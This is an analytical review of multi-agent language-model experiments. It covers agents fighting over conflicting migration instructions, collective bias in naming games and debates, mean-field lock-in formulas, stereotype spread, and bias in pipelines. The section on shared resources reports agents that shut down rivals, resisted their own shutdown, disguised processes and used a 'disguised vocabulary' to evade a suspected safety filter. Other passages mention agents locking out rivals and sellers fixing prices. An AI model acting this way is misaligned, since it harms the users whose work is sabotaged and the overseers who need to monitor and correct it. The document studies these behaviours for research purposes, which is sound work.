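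An experimenter could check whether agents generally choose tests that favour their own language by having each language's agent propose the test in a third of the runs. If Rust agents propose speed and TypeScript agents propose ease of maintenance, they are probably choosing tests that favour their language. If all three propose speed, it may be their default measure.

### What a truce does for the users

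*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, objects that the contest dropped the requests of two of the three users. But if the shared program can be in only one language, at least two requests fail however the conflict ends, so the number of dropped requests doesn't explain why the contest was a poor way to end it.

Counting completed migrations would favour the wrong endings. A lockout or a contest can end with one migration complete, while agents that stand down and wait for a human complete none, the same as agents in a conflict that never ends. But of these endings, only standing down leaves the decision to the people who gave the instructions.

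The users may know things that the agents do not. Suppose one user asked for TypeScript because her staff can maintain it. A speed test would not measure that, and she may not learn that the company has chosen Rust until something breaks. The blog post similarly attributes the failure to the agents taking the final decision away from the users.

The contest nevertheless came close to a good solution. The agents could have left the Python program running, finished the three versions in separate folders, published the speed results and let the users choose. This would have taken about as much work as the contest and left two agents with a finished version to hand over.

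Anthropic counts both standing down and holding a contest as truces, so the 98% does not show how often Mythos 5 returned the decision to a human. A report on such an experiment should include, for each ending, who made the decision, whether every user heard about it, whether the shared program still worked, and whether any hostile code remained on the machine.

### An accident with shared resources

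Agents have also fought when their instructions did not conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports on the company's pre-release tests, describes a group of Mythos 5 agents working on mathematical problems. Faulty software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call the model.

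Many of these agents shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised their processes, started decoys and wrote programs to stop duplicates. A shortage of resources and unexplained interruptions were apparently enough to cause this conflict. Nobody had given the agents competing goals, since one agent's solution to a problem did not prevent another's.

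Some of the agents also wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them when it found certain words, so they began to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This is more worrying than retaliation against a rival, because these agents were trying to evade oversight, even if the filter did not exist.

Anthropic found this case through automated monitoring of most of its internal use of the model, and it was the only one of its kind. Many agents took part, but they all ran in the same faulty set-up, so they count as one observation. Readers can't estimate how often accidentally sharing a folder leads to conflict, because the system card doesn't give the number of times Anthropic's agents shared one without conflict.

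### Missing information or a disposition to fight

The agents may fight because they mistake one another for attackers, or because they put their own task first even when they know that the others have equally legitimate instructions. If the first explanation is right, agents that know from the start who the others are and what their instructions say should commit far less sabotage. If the second is right, much of the sabotage should continue.

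The evidence is mixed on whether missing information causes these conflicts. The accident with the mathematical problems suggests that it does, because some of the agents were defending themselves against a filter that did not exist. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security likewise told TechRadar that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. However, missing information alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in the August experiment and Opus 4.6 seldom did, since all the models started equally ignorant. The newer model may be less inclined to fight, or it may work out what is going on more quickly.

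The existing logs could help a little, by letting an experimenter compare an agent's hostile acts before and after it first writes that the others have conflicting instructions. But agents don't reach this realization at random, and those more inclined to make peace may also be more inclined to look for an innocent explanation. To test whether the realization itself reduces hostility, the experimenter has to tell agents about the conflicting instructions and compare the results with the original set-up.

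A third explanation is that agents know about one another but do not know whose instruction should prevail. Three further arms, each adding something to the one before, would distinguish it from the other two:

| What the experimenter adds | If agents lacked knowledge of each other | If agents lacked a rule for deciding | If agents put their own task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the other agents and their instructions | Sabotage nearly stops | Some sabotage or deadlock remains | Sabotage continues |
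| A message board | Little further change | Agents discuss the conflict but may stall | Sabotage continues, perhaps alongside polite messages |
| A rule that says which instruction has priority | Little further change | The conflict ends | Agents whose task loses keep fighting |

Anthropic ran none of these arms and varied only the model. The agents in its experiment communicated by leaving files and notes in the code, so the message board would test whether an easier channel leads them to communicate sooner. A channel does not guarantee a result that users would accept, since the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment used their channel to fix prices.

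In a separate experiment, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a game, gave them a forum, and tried prompts that assigned roles or made one agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference. The agents shared a goal, so the result does not show how a priority rule would work between agents whose goals conflict, but it does suggest that naming a leader in the prompt may not be enough. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the chief executive had a title but no power to cancel work or control a budget.

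An experimenter could therefore test the rule of priority both as a sentence in the prompt and as a software restriction that lets only the agent with priority change the shared program. The restriction would be the better safeguard because it would prevent most of the damage whatever the cause. It is less useful for testing the explanation, because an agent might still try to lock others out and fail, so the experimenter would have to count attempts as well as successes.

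An experiment that compared only how runs end could miss a benefit from telling the agents about one another, because Mythos 5's truce rate is already 98% and has almost no room to rise. The share of runs with any sabotage and the time until the first hostile act would be more informative. If telling the agents reduced sabotage from 60% to 40% of runs, about 100 runs per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

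Two more controls would show whether agents disable accounts or hide their programs even when they have no rival. In one, all three agents would have the same target language and still not know about each other. In the other, one agent would work alone while a scheduled backup restored the Python version every hour. If the lone agent did these things, it would be treating an ordinary interruption as an attack.

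Anthropic also did not test groups of models from different developers, or groups that mixed different Claude models. In other experiments, it found that copies of one model often make the same choices, so they may agree unusually easily on how to end a conflict. A truce also requires every agent to agree. If three agents decided independently, a truce rate of 98% would mean that each agreed about 99.3% of the time. Replacing one of them with a model that agreed only half the time would lower the truce rate to about 49%.

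Real agents respond to one another, so a cooperative pair might persuade a stubborn third agent to cooperate, or might abandon restraint once the third attacked. The experimenter could find out which happens by running two Mythos 5 agents with one Opus 4.6 agent, then one Mythos 5 agent with two Opus 4.6 agents, before adding models from other companies.

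## Measuring whether a group is more biased than its members

If ten copies of a model all recommend American shares after a discussion, the discussion may have swayed them, or each copy may have been going to recommend American shares anyway. The group is more biased than its members only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to measure individual and collective bias under the same conditions and compare them.

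### The naming game, step by step

Flint and colleagues built on *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which reported that groups playing the naming game can become biased even when the individual agents are not. In this game, randomly paired agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees the other's choice and adds the encounter to its memory, which holds only the last five. The software keeps picking pairs until almost all recent encounters end in a match.

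The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the model chooses a word for Player 1. A series of different partners all appear as the same Player 2, so Player 2's choices may look erratic.

Individual bias is the probability that an agent chooses a given word when its memory is empty. Flint and colleagues call an agent neutral if this probability is within about 0.7 percentage points of 50%. Collective bias is the share of 1,000 runs in which the group settles on that word.

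These runs are simulations that use the model's stored word probabilities for each of 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues checked the stored probabilities against live answers for Microsoft's Phi-4 with a shorter memory. The two differed significantly in 4 of 64 memory states, about as many as expected by chance. They compared simulated groups with live ones in only three cases, with 20 to 50 live runs for each group size.

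### Stronger, new and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", in groups of 24 copies of the same model. Interaction sometimes amplified a bias. Llama agents that slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their individual preference would suggest. Interaction sometimes created a bias, as when neutral GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" usually settled on "African". It could also reverse one, as when groups of Llama agents that individually preferred "straight" settled on "gay".

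Llama groups settled on the same word in nearly every run, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild collective biases. For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly identical individual preferences, but Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Testing agents individually would not have predicted this difference.

Amplification is the weakest evidence that interaction matters, because a vote among agents that never communicate also amplifies a preference. If 25 such agents each choose a word 55% of the time, that word wins a majority in about 69% of cases. With 1,001 agents, it wins more than 99.9% of the time. The baseline should therefore include a vote among separate agents, as in debate experiments. Creation and reversal are better evidence, because a vote among neutral agents is equally likely to pick either word, and a vote among agents that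 prefer one word will not pick the other in most runs.

Flint and colleagues made a similar comparison with a simpler version of the game, in which agents' memories do not change their preferences. That version produced amplification but not creation or reversal, so those two effects seem to depend on how a model reacts to what it remembers.

An invented example shows how a reversal can begin. Suppose each agent chooses word A 55% of the time at first. In their first encounter, two agents match on A with probability 30.25%, match on B with probability 20.25% and fail to match with probability 49.5%. If agents repeat a successful word 90% of the time but choose B 65% of the time after a failure, the share choosing A in their next encounter is

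$$0.3025 \times 0.9 + 0.2025 \times 0.1 + 0.495 \times 0.35 \approx 0.47.$$

Word A has lost its lead after one encounter because of how the agents react to failure, which a test with an empty memory cannot detect. Experimenters who want to predict a group's behavior should therefore also test individual agents with memories of matches and failures.

### Why chance decides in small groups

The same model can look mildly biased in a small group and completely biased in a large one. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues found a steep rise. The last column shows how often "African" would win a vote among separate agents with the largest preference for it that still counts as neutral, 50.7%, if a coin toss settled ties:

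| Agents in the group | Runs ending on "African" | Vote without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 51% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 52% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% |

The 2025 preprint gave 62.6% for groups of three and the same figures for the other sizes. The conclusion is the same with either figure for groups of three. A small hidden preference could explain part of the bias in very large groups, but not the 98.1% in groups of 100.

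In a small group, a few chance matches can decide the outcome. When two of three agents match on "White", both have a reason to repeat it, and the third agent soon meets one of them, so the group settles within a few rounds. Flint and colleagues count $N$ encounters as one round in a group of $N$ agents, so a group of three makes six choices per round. If agents chose at random, the share choosing "White" in a round would typically differ from 50% by about 20 percentage points.

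A group of 1,000 makes 2,000 choices in a round, so the typical chance deviation is only about 1 percentage point. A slight but consistent tendency in how agents react to their memories then outweighs chance and pushes every run the same way. Early matches on "White" in one part of the group have little effect on the rest.

Flint and colleagues confirmed this with deterministic equations that track the share of agents in each memory state in an infinitely large group. For most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word is stable, meaning the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Agreement on the other word is sometimes stable too, but a large group that starts with empty memories does not reach it.

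The outcome becomes certain with a group of just two Llama agents for "short" and "tall", but it takes about 10,000 Qwen agents for "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so an experimenter who tested only pairs would find the opposite preference. A company that plans to run 50 agents should therefore test groups of about 50.

Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Large groups also failed to agree in work by De Marzo and colleagues, where agents could see everyone's current choice, unlike the agents here.

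### A formula for lock-in

A group locks in when its members settle on one option and keep choosing it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) adapts a formula from the physics of magnets to explain when this happens. The formula is a mean-field rule, in which each agent responds to the group's average choice rather than to particular members.

One option counts as $+1$ and the other as $-1$, and $m$ is the average choice. An even split gives $m = 0$, and unanimity for the first option gives $m = 1$. Let $J$ be conformity, meaning how strongly an agent follows the average, and let $h$ be the agent's individual bias towards the first option. The total pull towards that option is $Jm + h$. Let $b = 1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, so $b$ is large when agents nearly always follow the pull and small when they choose almost at random.

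As in the formula for choosing the next word, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its score. Writing $x = b(Jm + h)$, an agent chooses the first option with probability

$$P(+1) = \frac{e^{x}}{e^{x} + e^{-x}}.$$

Its expected choice is the probability of $+1$ minus the probability of $-1$:

$$P(+1) - P(-1) = \frac{e^{x} - e^{-x}}{e^{x} + e^{-x}} = \tanh x.$$

In a large group, the average choice is almost equal to the expected choice. The average in the next round, $m'$, is therefore

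$$m' = \tanh[b(Jm + h)].$$

The curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their agents is the same rule with no individual bias.

Take a slight bias of $bh = 0.05$. An agent on its own chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time. If a group starts there, the share choosing that option develops as follows:

| Round | $bJ = 0.5$ | $bJ = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 56.2% |
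| 3 | 54.4% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 54.9% | 90.1% |
| Final | 55% ($m \approx 0.10$) | 94% ($m \approx 0.88$) |

The dividing line is $bJ = 1$. When $x$ is small, $\tanh x$ is close to $x$, so each round multiplies the existing lead by about $bJ$ and adds $bh$. With $bJ = 0.5$, the lead settles near $0.05/(1 - 0.5) = 0.10$. With $bJ = 1.5$, it grows every round until nearly everyone agrees.

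With $bJ = 1.5$, the group can also settle on the option that its members slightly disfavour, near $m = -0.83$. This happens if $m$ falls below about $-0.10$, meaning that more than 55% choose that option. The first answers alone put a group of 11 past this point in 22% of runs, compared with about one run in a million for a group of 1,001.

Small groups therefore show a gradual change near $bJ = 1$, where the formula predicts a steep one. Some small groups reach agreement by chance below this threshold, and others get stuck on the disfavoured option above it, so the average over many runs rises gradually as conformity increases.

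Okawa's main measure is the absolute value of $m$, which needs its own baseline. Eleven agents choosing at random never split evenly, and their $|m|$ averages 0.25 across runs, so a score of 0.25 in a group of that size is no evidence of a collective bias. The absolute value also hides whether the group locked in on the option that its members favoured.

For debates, Okawa replaces $J$ with the influence of a single peer multiplied by the number of peers an agent reads. Lock-in should then be more likely when agents read more peers. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for most models, the majority's influence weakened as the group grew, so the influence per peer is probably not constant. Experimenters should measure conformity at the group size they intend to use rather than extrapolate from three agents to a hundred.

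### Testing the formula

Okawa tested the rule mainly with groups of 11 agents that chose between the letters "O" and "I", or decided whether Jane or John should get a task. After each round, the agents saw the others' choices and could change their own. She set the size of the individual bias by raising the model's score for one option. This makes the test more convincing than one that relies on a model's existing bias.

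The results broadly matched the formula. At low temperature, a weak bias was enough to produce nearly complete agreement, while at higher temperatures the same bias had much less effect. Letting agents read fewer peers also reduced lock-in. Showing agents one another's confidence increases conformity according to the text, but reduces it according to a caption.

She then used tasks that resemble real decisions. In the investment task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest \$10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own over seven rounds. She measured bias as the share of the money in American assets. At temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled on heavily American portfolios within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, they resisted this and earned better returns relative to a global stock index.

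The change after the first round suggests that reading the other proposals mattered. A control in which agents revise their portfolios without seeing any others would make this clearer. The measure also needs a reference point, because American companies account for more than half the value of the world's stock markets, and a portfolio without them would not be neutral. The returns are weak evidence that less American portfolios were better investments, because the data cover only the five weeks from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, and Okawa acknowledges that short-lived market movements could have affected the results.

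In the judging task, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to the same 148 questions. At low temperature, the judges quickly agreed with one another, favoured their own model's answers and agreed less often with human judges. The human judgements make this stronger evidence than the investment task, because they show that the judges' preference made their decisions worse. The GPT-4 judges' preference for GPT-4 answers would not be enough to show bias by itself, because those answers may often have been better.

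### Is low temperature the cause?

Okawa treats temperature as noise that keeps a group from locking in, but lowering the temperature makes even a lone agent more one-sided, because $b$ multiplies both conformity and individual bias in the formula. An agent that chooses an option 52.5% of the time at temperature 1 would choose it 73% of the time at 0.1 and 99% at 0.02. At a low enough temperature, a group of such agents would look locked in even if they had never communicated.

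Okawa's own estimates of conformity from the Jane and John debates support this explanation. They were negative for the GPT models, meaning that the models tended to move away from their peers' choices. Negative conformity cannot cause lock-in, so where GPT agents agreed almost completely at low temperature, a shared individual bias is a likelier cause, unless their conformity changes with temperature.

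In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) measured the two causes separately. He arranged copies of a small model on a grid. Each copy could see whether its four neighbours' current answers were "yes" or "no". He asked each one "What state would you like to have?", and neither answer was better. He counted how often a copy said "yes" for each combination of neighbours' answers, then repeated the experiment with the labels swapped to detect any preference for one of the words.

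If $k$ is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no", his model of the agents' choices is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2(\tilde h + \tilde J k),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the individual bias and $\tilde J$ the influence of one neighbour, both after temperature has had its effect. The bias was much larger in all three models. Llama 3.1 8B followed its neighbours most, with $\tilde J \approx 0.35$ and $\tilde h \approx 2.8$ at the lowest temperature. Even when all four neighbours said "no", such an agent would say "yes" about 94% of the time. Phi-4 mini hardly responded to its neighbours at all. De Nobili concludes that these groups reached "consensus by shared preference".

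He describes Llama's bias as eight times as strong as its neighbours' influence, but that ratio compares the bias with a single neighbour. Four neighbours who agree have a combined influence half as strong as the bias. The method shows why a group agrees, but not whether it is right. He suggests that agreement is good evidence when influence outweighs bias, but this does not follow, because agents that copy one another are no more independent than agents that share a bias.

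The finding is compatible with Flint and colleagues' results because their agents earned points for matching and remembered past encounters, while De Nobili's had no reason to agree and no memory. Bias in agents with empty memories also cannot explain a reversal. In De Nobili's preliminary trials, other prompts dramatically changed the balance between bias and influence, so his figures describe only these three small models with this prompt.

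Raising the temperature weakened both the bias and the neighbours' influence, at rates that differed between models. Mistral 7B stayed almost unanimous even at a temperature of 3.2. Temperature is therefore a poor substitute for noise in the communication between agents. An experimenter can test that noise by keeping the temperature fixed and replacing a random fraction of the answers each agent reads with coin tosses. This weakens the neighbours' influence without changing the individual bias. In the example with $bJ = 1.5$, replacing half of the answers lowers the effective value to 0.75, and the share of agents choosing the favoured option falls from 94% to about 60%. If that share hardly falls in a real experiment, the agents were probably agreeing because of a shared preference.

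Whatever the method, the fair comparison for a group at temperature 0.1 is a single agent at temperature 0.1. Raising the temperature may also make an agent less likely to act on good reasons. Under the formula, an agent that chooses the right answer 88% of the time at temperature 1 chooses it only 73% of the time at temperature 2. Okawa's judges did not show this effect, but agents working on tasks with a clear right answer might.

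### Mixing models

Copies of a model share the same biases, so using different models is an obvious way to reduce lock-in. Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) with groups that mixed these models, all at temperature 1.2. As she varied the added bias, the average choice ranged from $-0.7$ to $0.5$ in the groups of copies, but only from $-0.5$ to $0.2$ in the mixed groups.

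The formula suggests why. Suppose half of a large group has $bJ = 0.5$ and the other half $bJ = 1.5$, all with the same slight bias. The group settles near $m = 0.43$, with about 72% choosing the favoured option, because the less conformist half keeps the others from reaching near-unanimity.

Mixing models with opposite biases may work less well than it appears from an average over runs. If all the agents have $bJ = 1.5$, but half lean slightly one way and half the other, each large group still locks in at about 93%. Chance decides which option wins, so the average of $m$ over many runs is close to zero. An experimenter who reported only that average would conclude that mixing had removed the problem, although each run still ended almost as one-sided as before. Reports should therefore give the averages of both $m$ and $|m|$. Okawa's comparison uses the signed average over 20 runs, so we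 can't tell from it how far the mixed groups locked in less and how far they locked in on different options.

In the investment and judging tasks, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models. The investment groups combined temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and the judging groups used temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7. She reports that the mixed groups were less biased and performed better than groups with a single temperature. Under her formula, though, such a narrow mix should make little difference. If the pull $Jm + h$ is 1.5, the expected choice is 0.7616 for agents at temperature 1.5 and 0.7619 for an even mix of the three investment temperatures.

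The mixed groups had six agents for investment and ten for judging, while the groups in her first experiments had ten for investment and six for judging. Unless the comparison groups were the same size as the mixed groups, group size could account for some of the improvement. The evidence for mixing models comes from groups of three choosing between two options, so it doesn't show that a mixed panel of investment advisers or judges will be less biased.

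### Decisions with a middle option

With only two options, a group cannot compromise. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, gave 18 agents a funding decision with three: full, partial or no funding for a project, with a second project competing for the money. The experimenter assigned each agent an opening opinion. In each of 90 rounds, two randomly chosen agents read each other's opinions and stated new ones in their own words. Averaged over 20 simulations, the final opinions included these:

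| Model | Opening opinions | Project | Full | Partial | None or no amount stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | One third each | Neutral ("Thing A") | 0.3% | 96.9% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16 of 18 for full funding | Neutral ("Thing A") | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | One third each | "Destructive bombs" | 1.1% | 66.1% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | One third each | Neutral ("Thing A") | 0.8% | 8.3% | 90.8% |

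Llama groups moved to the middle even when 16 of the 18 agents started out in favour of full funding, whereas following the majority would have led them to full funding. The agents often said they wanted a balanced compromise, although when two agents already agreed, they usually kept their position. This is a collective preference for compromise, which the naming game could not have revealed because it has no middle option.

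The same tendency could override the models' reluctance to support something harmful. Two-thirds of Llama agents ended up in favour of partial funding for bombs, though the result varied widely between simulations. When agents had to pick one of the three options instead of writing freely, groups mostly settled on partial funding, even for bombs, so the form of the answer can change the bias that an experiment finds. In groups that started with 16 supporters of full funding for the neutral project, 28.1% of Llama agents ended up in favour of full funding when they could see their own past opinions, compared with 6.7% when they could not.

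This study does not show that the groups were more biased than their members, because the agents did not choose their opening opinions. Llama might also recommend partial funding for bombs when asked alone. Asking separate copies of the model the same question, with the same three options and no opening opinion, would measure individual bias.

### From words to consequential decisions

When a group in the naming game chooses "African" over "White", the words refer to nothing, and agents earn points only for matching. A real committee of agents, by contrast, should choose the better investment or the more deserving project, and good evidence might overcome a bias that decides the outcome when the options are equal. Flint and colleagues found that the effect of group size persisted when agents added short justifications to their choices, but they have not yet established whether reversals persist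 too. They also caution that biases may differ in more realistic tasks.

An experiment could add the missing features one at a time. Suppose a museum can afford to restore one of two paintings, and their files differ only in the country each painting comes from. The experimenter swaps the countries in half of the runs, so that a preference for one country cannot come from anything else in the files. Agents first choose separately, and a vote among them is the baseline. Groups then discuss the choice. One arm rewards them for agreeing, and another rewards them for choosing the painting in greater need of repair.

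In further runs, one painting is clearly in worse condition. If a group favours a country only when the paintings are equally damaged, its bias only breaks ties, which still matters if ties are common. If the group also passes over the more damaged painting more often than the vote does, the discussion has made the decision worse. The experimenter should repeat these runs at the group size and temperature the museum would use, since both can change the result.

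## Social bias in groups and pipelines: when it grows and when it cancels

Developers sometimes give a decision to several agents in the hope that their prejudices will cancel out. How far they do depends on how much of the bias the agents have in common. Let agent $i$'s bias be

$$b_i = s + d_i,$$

where $s$ is the part that all the agents share and $d_i$ is the part peculiar to that agent. Averaging the agents' judgements shrinks only the second part.

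Suppose a museum asks four agents to score job applications out of 100. To measure their bias, an experimenter gives them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and records how many points higher each agent scores the man. Two agents favour men by 7 points, and two favour women by 1 point, which counts as $-1$. The shared part of the bias is 3, and the individual parts are $+4$, $+4$, $-4$ and $-4$. The individual parts sum to zero, so the group's average bias is 3.

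The individual parts happened to balance, so they cancelled exactly. If each agent's individual part is instead $+4$ or $-4$ at random, the average of these parts across $N$ agents is typically $4/\sqrt{N}$ points from zero, which is 2 points for four agents and 0.4 for a hundred. The shared 3 points remain however many agents the museum adds. The typical size of the bias is therefore $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ points for one agent, $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6$ for four and about 3 for a hundred.

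This assumes that the agents work separately. Suppose instead that one agent publishes its score first and the other three each move halfway towards it. If the first agent favours men by 7 points, the others end up at 7, 3 and 3, and the average rises from 3 to 5. If an agent that slightly favours women goes first, the average falls to 1. Over many groups the average bias is still 3 points, but its typical size rises from 3.6 to 4.0, because the part of the bias specific to the first agent has spread to the others and no longer cancels out.

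If all four agents instead read one another's scores and move equally towards the average, the average stays at 3. Compromise alone therefore can't make a group more biased on average. The agents must also do something else, such as exaggerate what they read or react to it unevenly, as happened in the naming game of Flint and colleagues.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model probably share most of their bias, because they make similar choices about almost everything. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have talked to one another and divided up the work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players gain by betraying one another but all lose if everyone does, the agents chose the same strategy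 and all betrayed one another at the same moment.

Similar choices do more damage when agents need the same limited resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Very different agents might also do this when capacity is scarce, so comparing the results with those of a mixed group of models would show how much the similarity contributed. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all be copies of Claude.

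Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure of redundancy among agents built on the same model. In the museum example, four copies that each favour men by 3 points would agree perfectly, but their agreement would not show whether the scores were fair.

### Stereotypes that appear during a conversation

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, tracked stereotyped answers from round to round in groups of four agents. They used multiple-choice questions that gave too little information to answer. For example, a question might mention a young and an old employee and ask which one struggled with the new software. The right answer is "unknown", and the other two options each rely on a stereotype.

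The researchers measured three things after each round of conversation:

| Measure | Definition | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Share of conversations in which the first stereotyped answer appears in this round | About 70% |
| Propagation | Share of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer already given in the conversation, out of those that could | Over 80% |
| Amplification | Number of agents with stereotyped answers now, divided by the number at the start | Over 3 |

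These are peaks from particular models and settings. The threefold amplification came from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, when the agents were told to compete. Emergence and propagation were highest in the first round of conversation and then fell quickly.

Amplification is a ratio, so the same increase in stereotyped answers gives a lower ratio for a model that starts with more of them. A rise from 10 to 25 stereotyped answers gives a ratio of 2.5, while a rise from 200 to 300 gives only 1.5, despite adding 100 stereotyped answers instead of 15. Nguyen and colleagues found the same mismatch. A small GPT model amplified bias most when agents cooperated or debated, yet more of those conversations ended without any stereotyped answer than when the agents competed.

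That final share, which they call robustness, is easier to interpret. On BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes, GPT-4.1-mini had these results:

| Set-up | Agents represent the groups in the question | Agents represent other groups | Agents represent no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
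| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 71.8% | 86.5% |

A group passes only if all four agents avoid the stereotype, a stricter test than one agent faces. If four independent agents each avoided it 93.1% of the time, all four would do so in only 75% of conversations. The cooperating agents without a group identity matched the single agent's score despite the stricter test, so there is no sign that talking made them more biased.

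Competition did make the agents in the first column more biased. A single agent there gave a stereotyped answer 13.6% of the time. Even if four such agents never did so on the same question, at most 54.4% of conversations would contain a stereotyped answer, so at least 45.6% would pass. Only 26.7% passed when the agents competed. This is the only one of the 81 group results Nguyen and colleagues report, across three tests and three models, that is too low to be explained by the stricter test. Many of the other drops may also reflect more bias, since copies of one model tend to err on the same questions, but the comparison with a single agent cannot prove it.

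The researchers suggest that stereotypes spread so fast in the first round because several agents start with the same ones. If so, much of what they count as propagation is shared bias that each agent would have expressed anyway. A better baseline would have four agents answer separately and then reconsider without reading one another's answers.

Agents seem to show less bias when they read messages from fewer peers. In groups of five cooperating copies of Llama 3.1 70B, 70.7% of conversations passed when every agent read all the others' messages, and 83.9% passed when the agents formed a chain. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 81.8% and 86.9%. This is expected if one agent's bias spreads to the agents that read its messages.

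### What a pipeline passes on

In a pipeline, the first agent has an outsized influence because later agents build on its reasons. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) adapted a set of yes-or-no questions about whether someone should get something, such as a visa or a kidney transplant. Models answer yes for almost everyone, so the questions reveal little bias. In the new version, Discrim-Eval-Open, three people of different ages, genders and races are in the same situation, and the agents must decide which of them should have priority. Each agent divides a probability of 1 among the three and gives a reason.

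The researchers measure how lopsided the division is with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For three options, as their worked examples calculate it, this is

$$G = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min}).$$

An even split scores 0, and a split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.27. In a chain of four identical agents, the average score rose from the first agent to the last for seven of eight models. The gap between the most and least favoured person grew from 11.6 to 16.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 40 to 58 for DeepSeek-R1, but shrank from 22 to 18 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

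Bias still generally rose when Li and colleagues gave agents professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant) or functions (judging, analysing, reflecting and summarising). The reflecting agent sometimes made the division more even, but the summarising agent usually undid this. Bias also rose when agents worked in parallel or read several predecessors, and it rose most steeply when the researchers repeated a fully connected group several times. With two DeepSeek models, the division became more lopsided when agents read all the earlier reasons than when they read only the last.

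Choices can be more lopsided without being more prejudiced. In one scenario, the candidates for a kidney are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents favour the youngest because he would benefit from it for longer. In another, only one of three job candidates has launched a diversity initiative, and all four agents mention it in their reasons. The prompt also tells agents to consider age, race and gender, so the Gini coefficient counts some instruction-following as bias.

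The Gini coefficient also does not show which groups benefit. If discussion made agents favour older people more strongly in half of the scenarios and younger people in the other half, the coefficient would rise even though neither age group had gained overall. Li and colleagues found that a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents ended up favouring younger people, women and Black people, but they report this only for the last agent's choices, so it is unclear how much the chain added. Running each scenario three times, with the personal details rotated among the three candidates, would separate a preference for a group from a preference for the candidate with the better case.

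They also report that a sentence they describe as neutral can trigger bias. They added to a visa scenario the statement that innovative achievements "are often accomplished by young people in society", which offers a reason to prefer the young. In the transcripts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the youngest applicant's probability was 0.4 without the sentence. With it, the first agent gave him 0.6 and the other three 0.7, so two-thirds of the increase came before any agent had read another's answer. The example shows that irrelevant context can sway a model, but with only one scenario it is weak evidence about groups.

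### Planting the bias

An experimenter who plants a bias knows its size and direction in advance. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would fail a course, and secretly told some of the agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. They scored the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instruction lowers women's rate from 30% to 20% and raises men's from 30% to 34%, the score is 14 points.

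In the simplest set-up, one agent predicts alone. In the longest, one agent explains patterns in the data, a second predicts, and an ordinary statistical program makes its own prediction. If the two predictions agree, the program's prediction stands, and if they differ, a third agent acts as judge. With instructions to favour women in a mathematics course, the scores were:

| Model | One biased agent, working alone | Longest pipeline: sum of the scores when one agent at a time is biased | Longest pipeline: all three agents biased |
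|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 38.7 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
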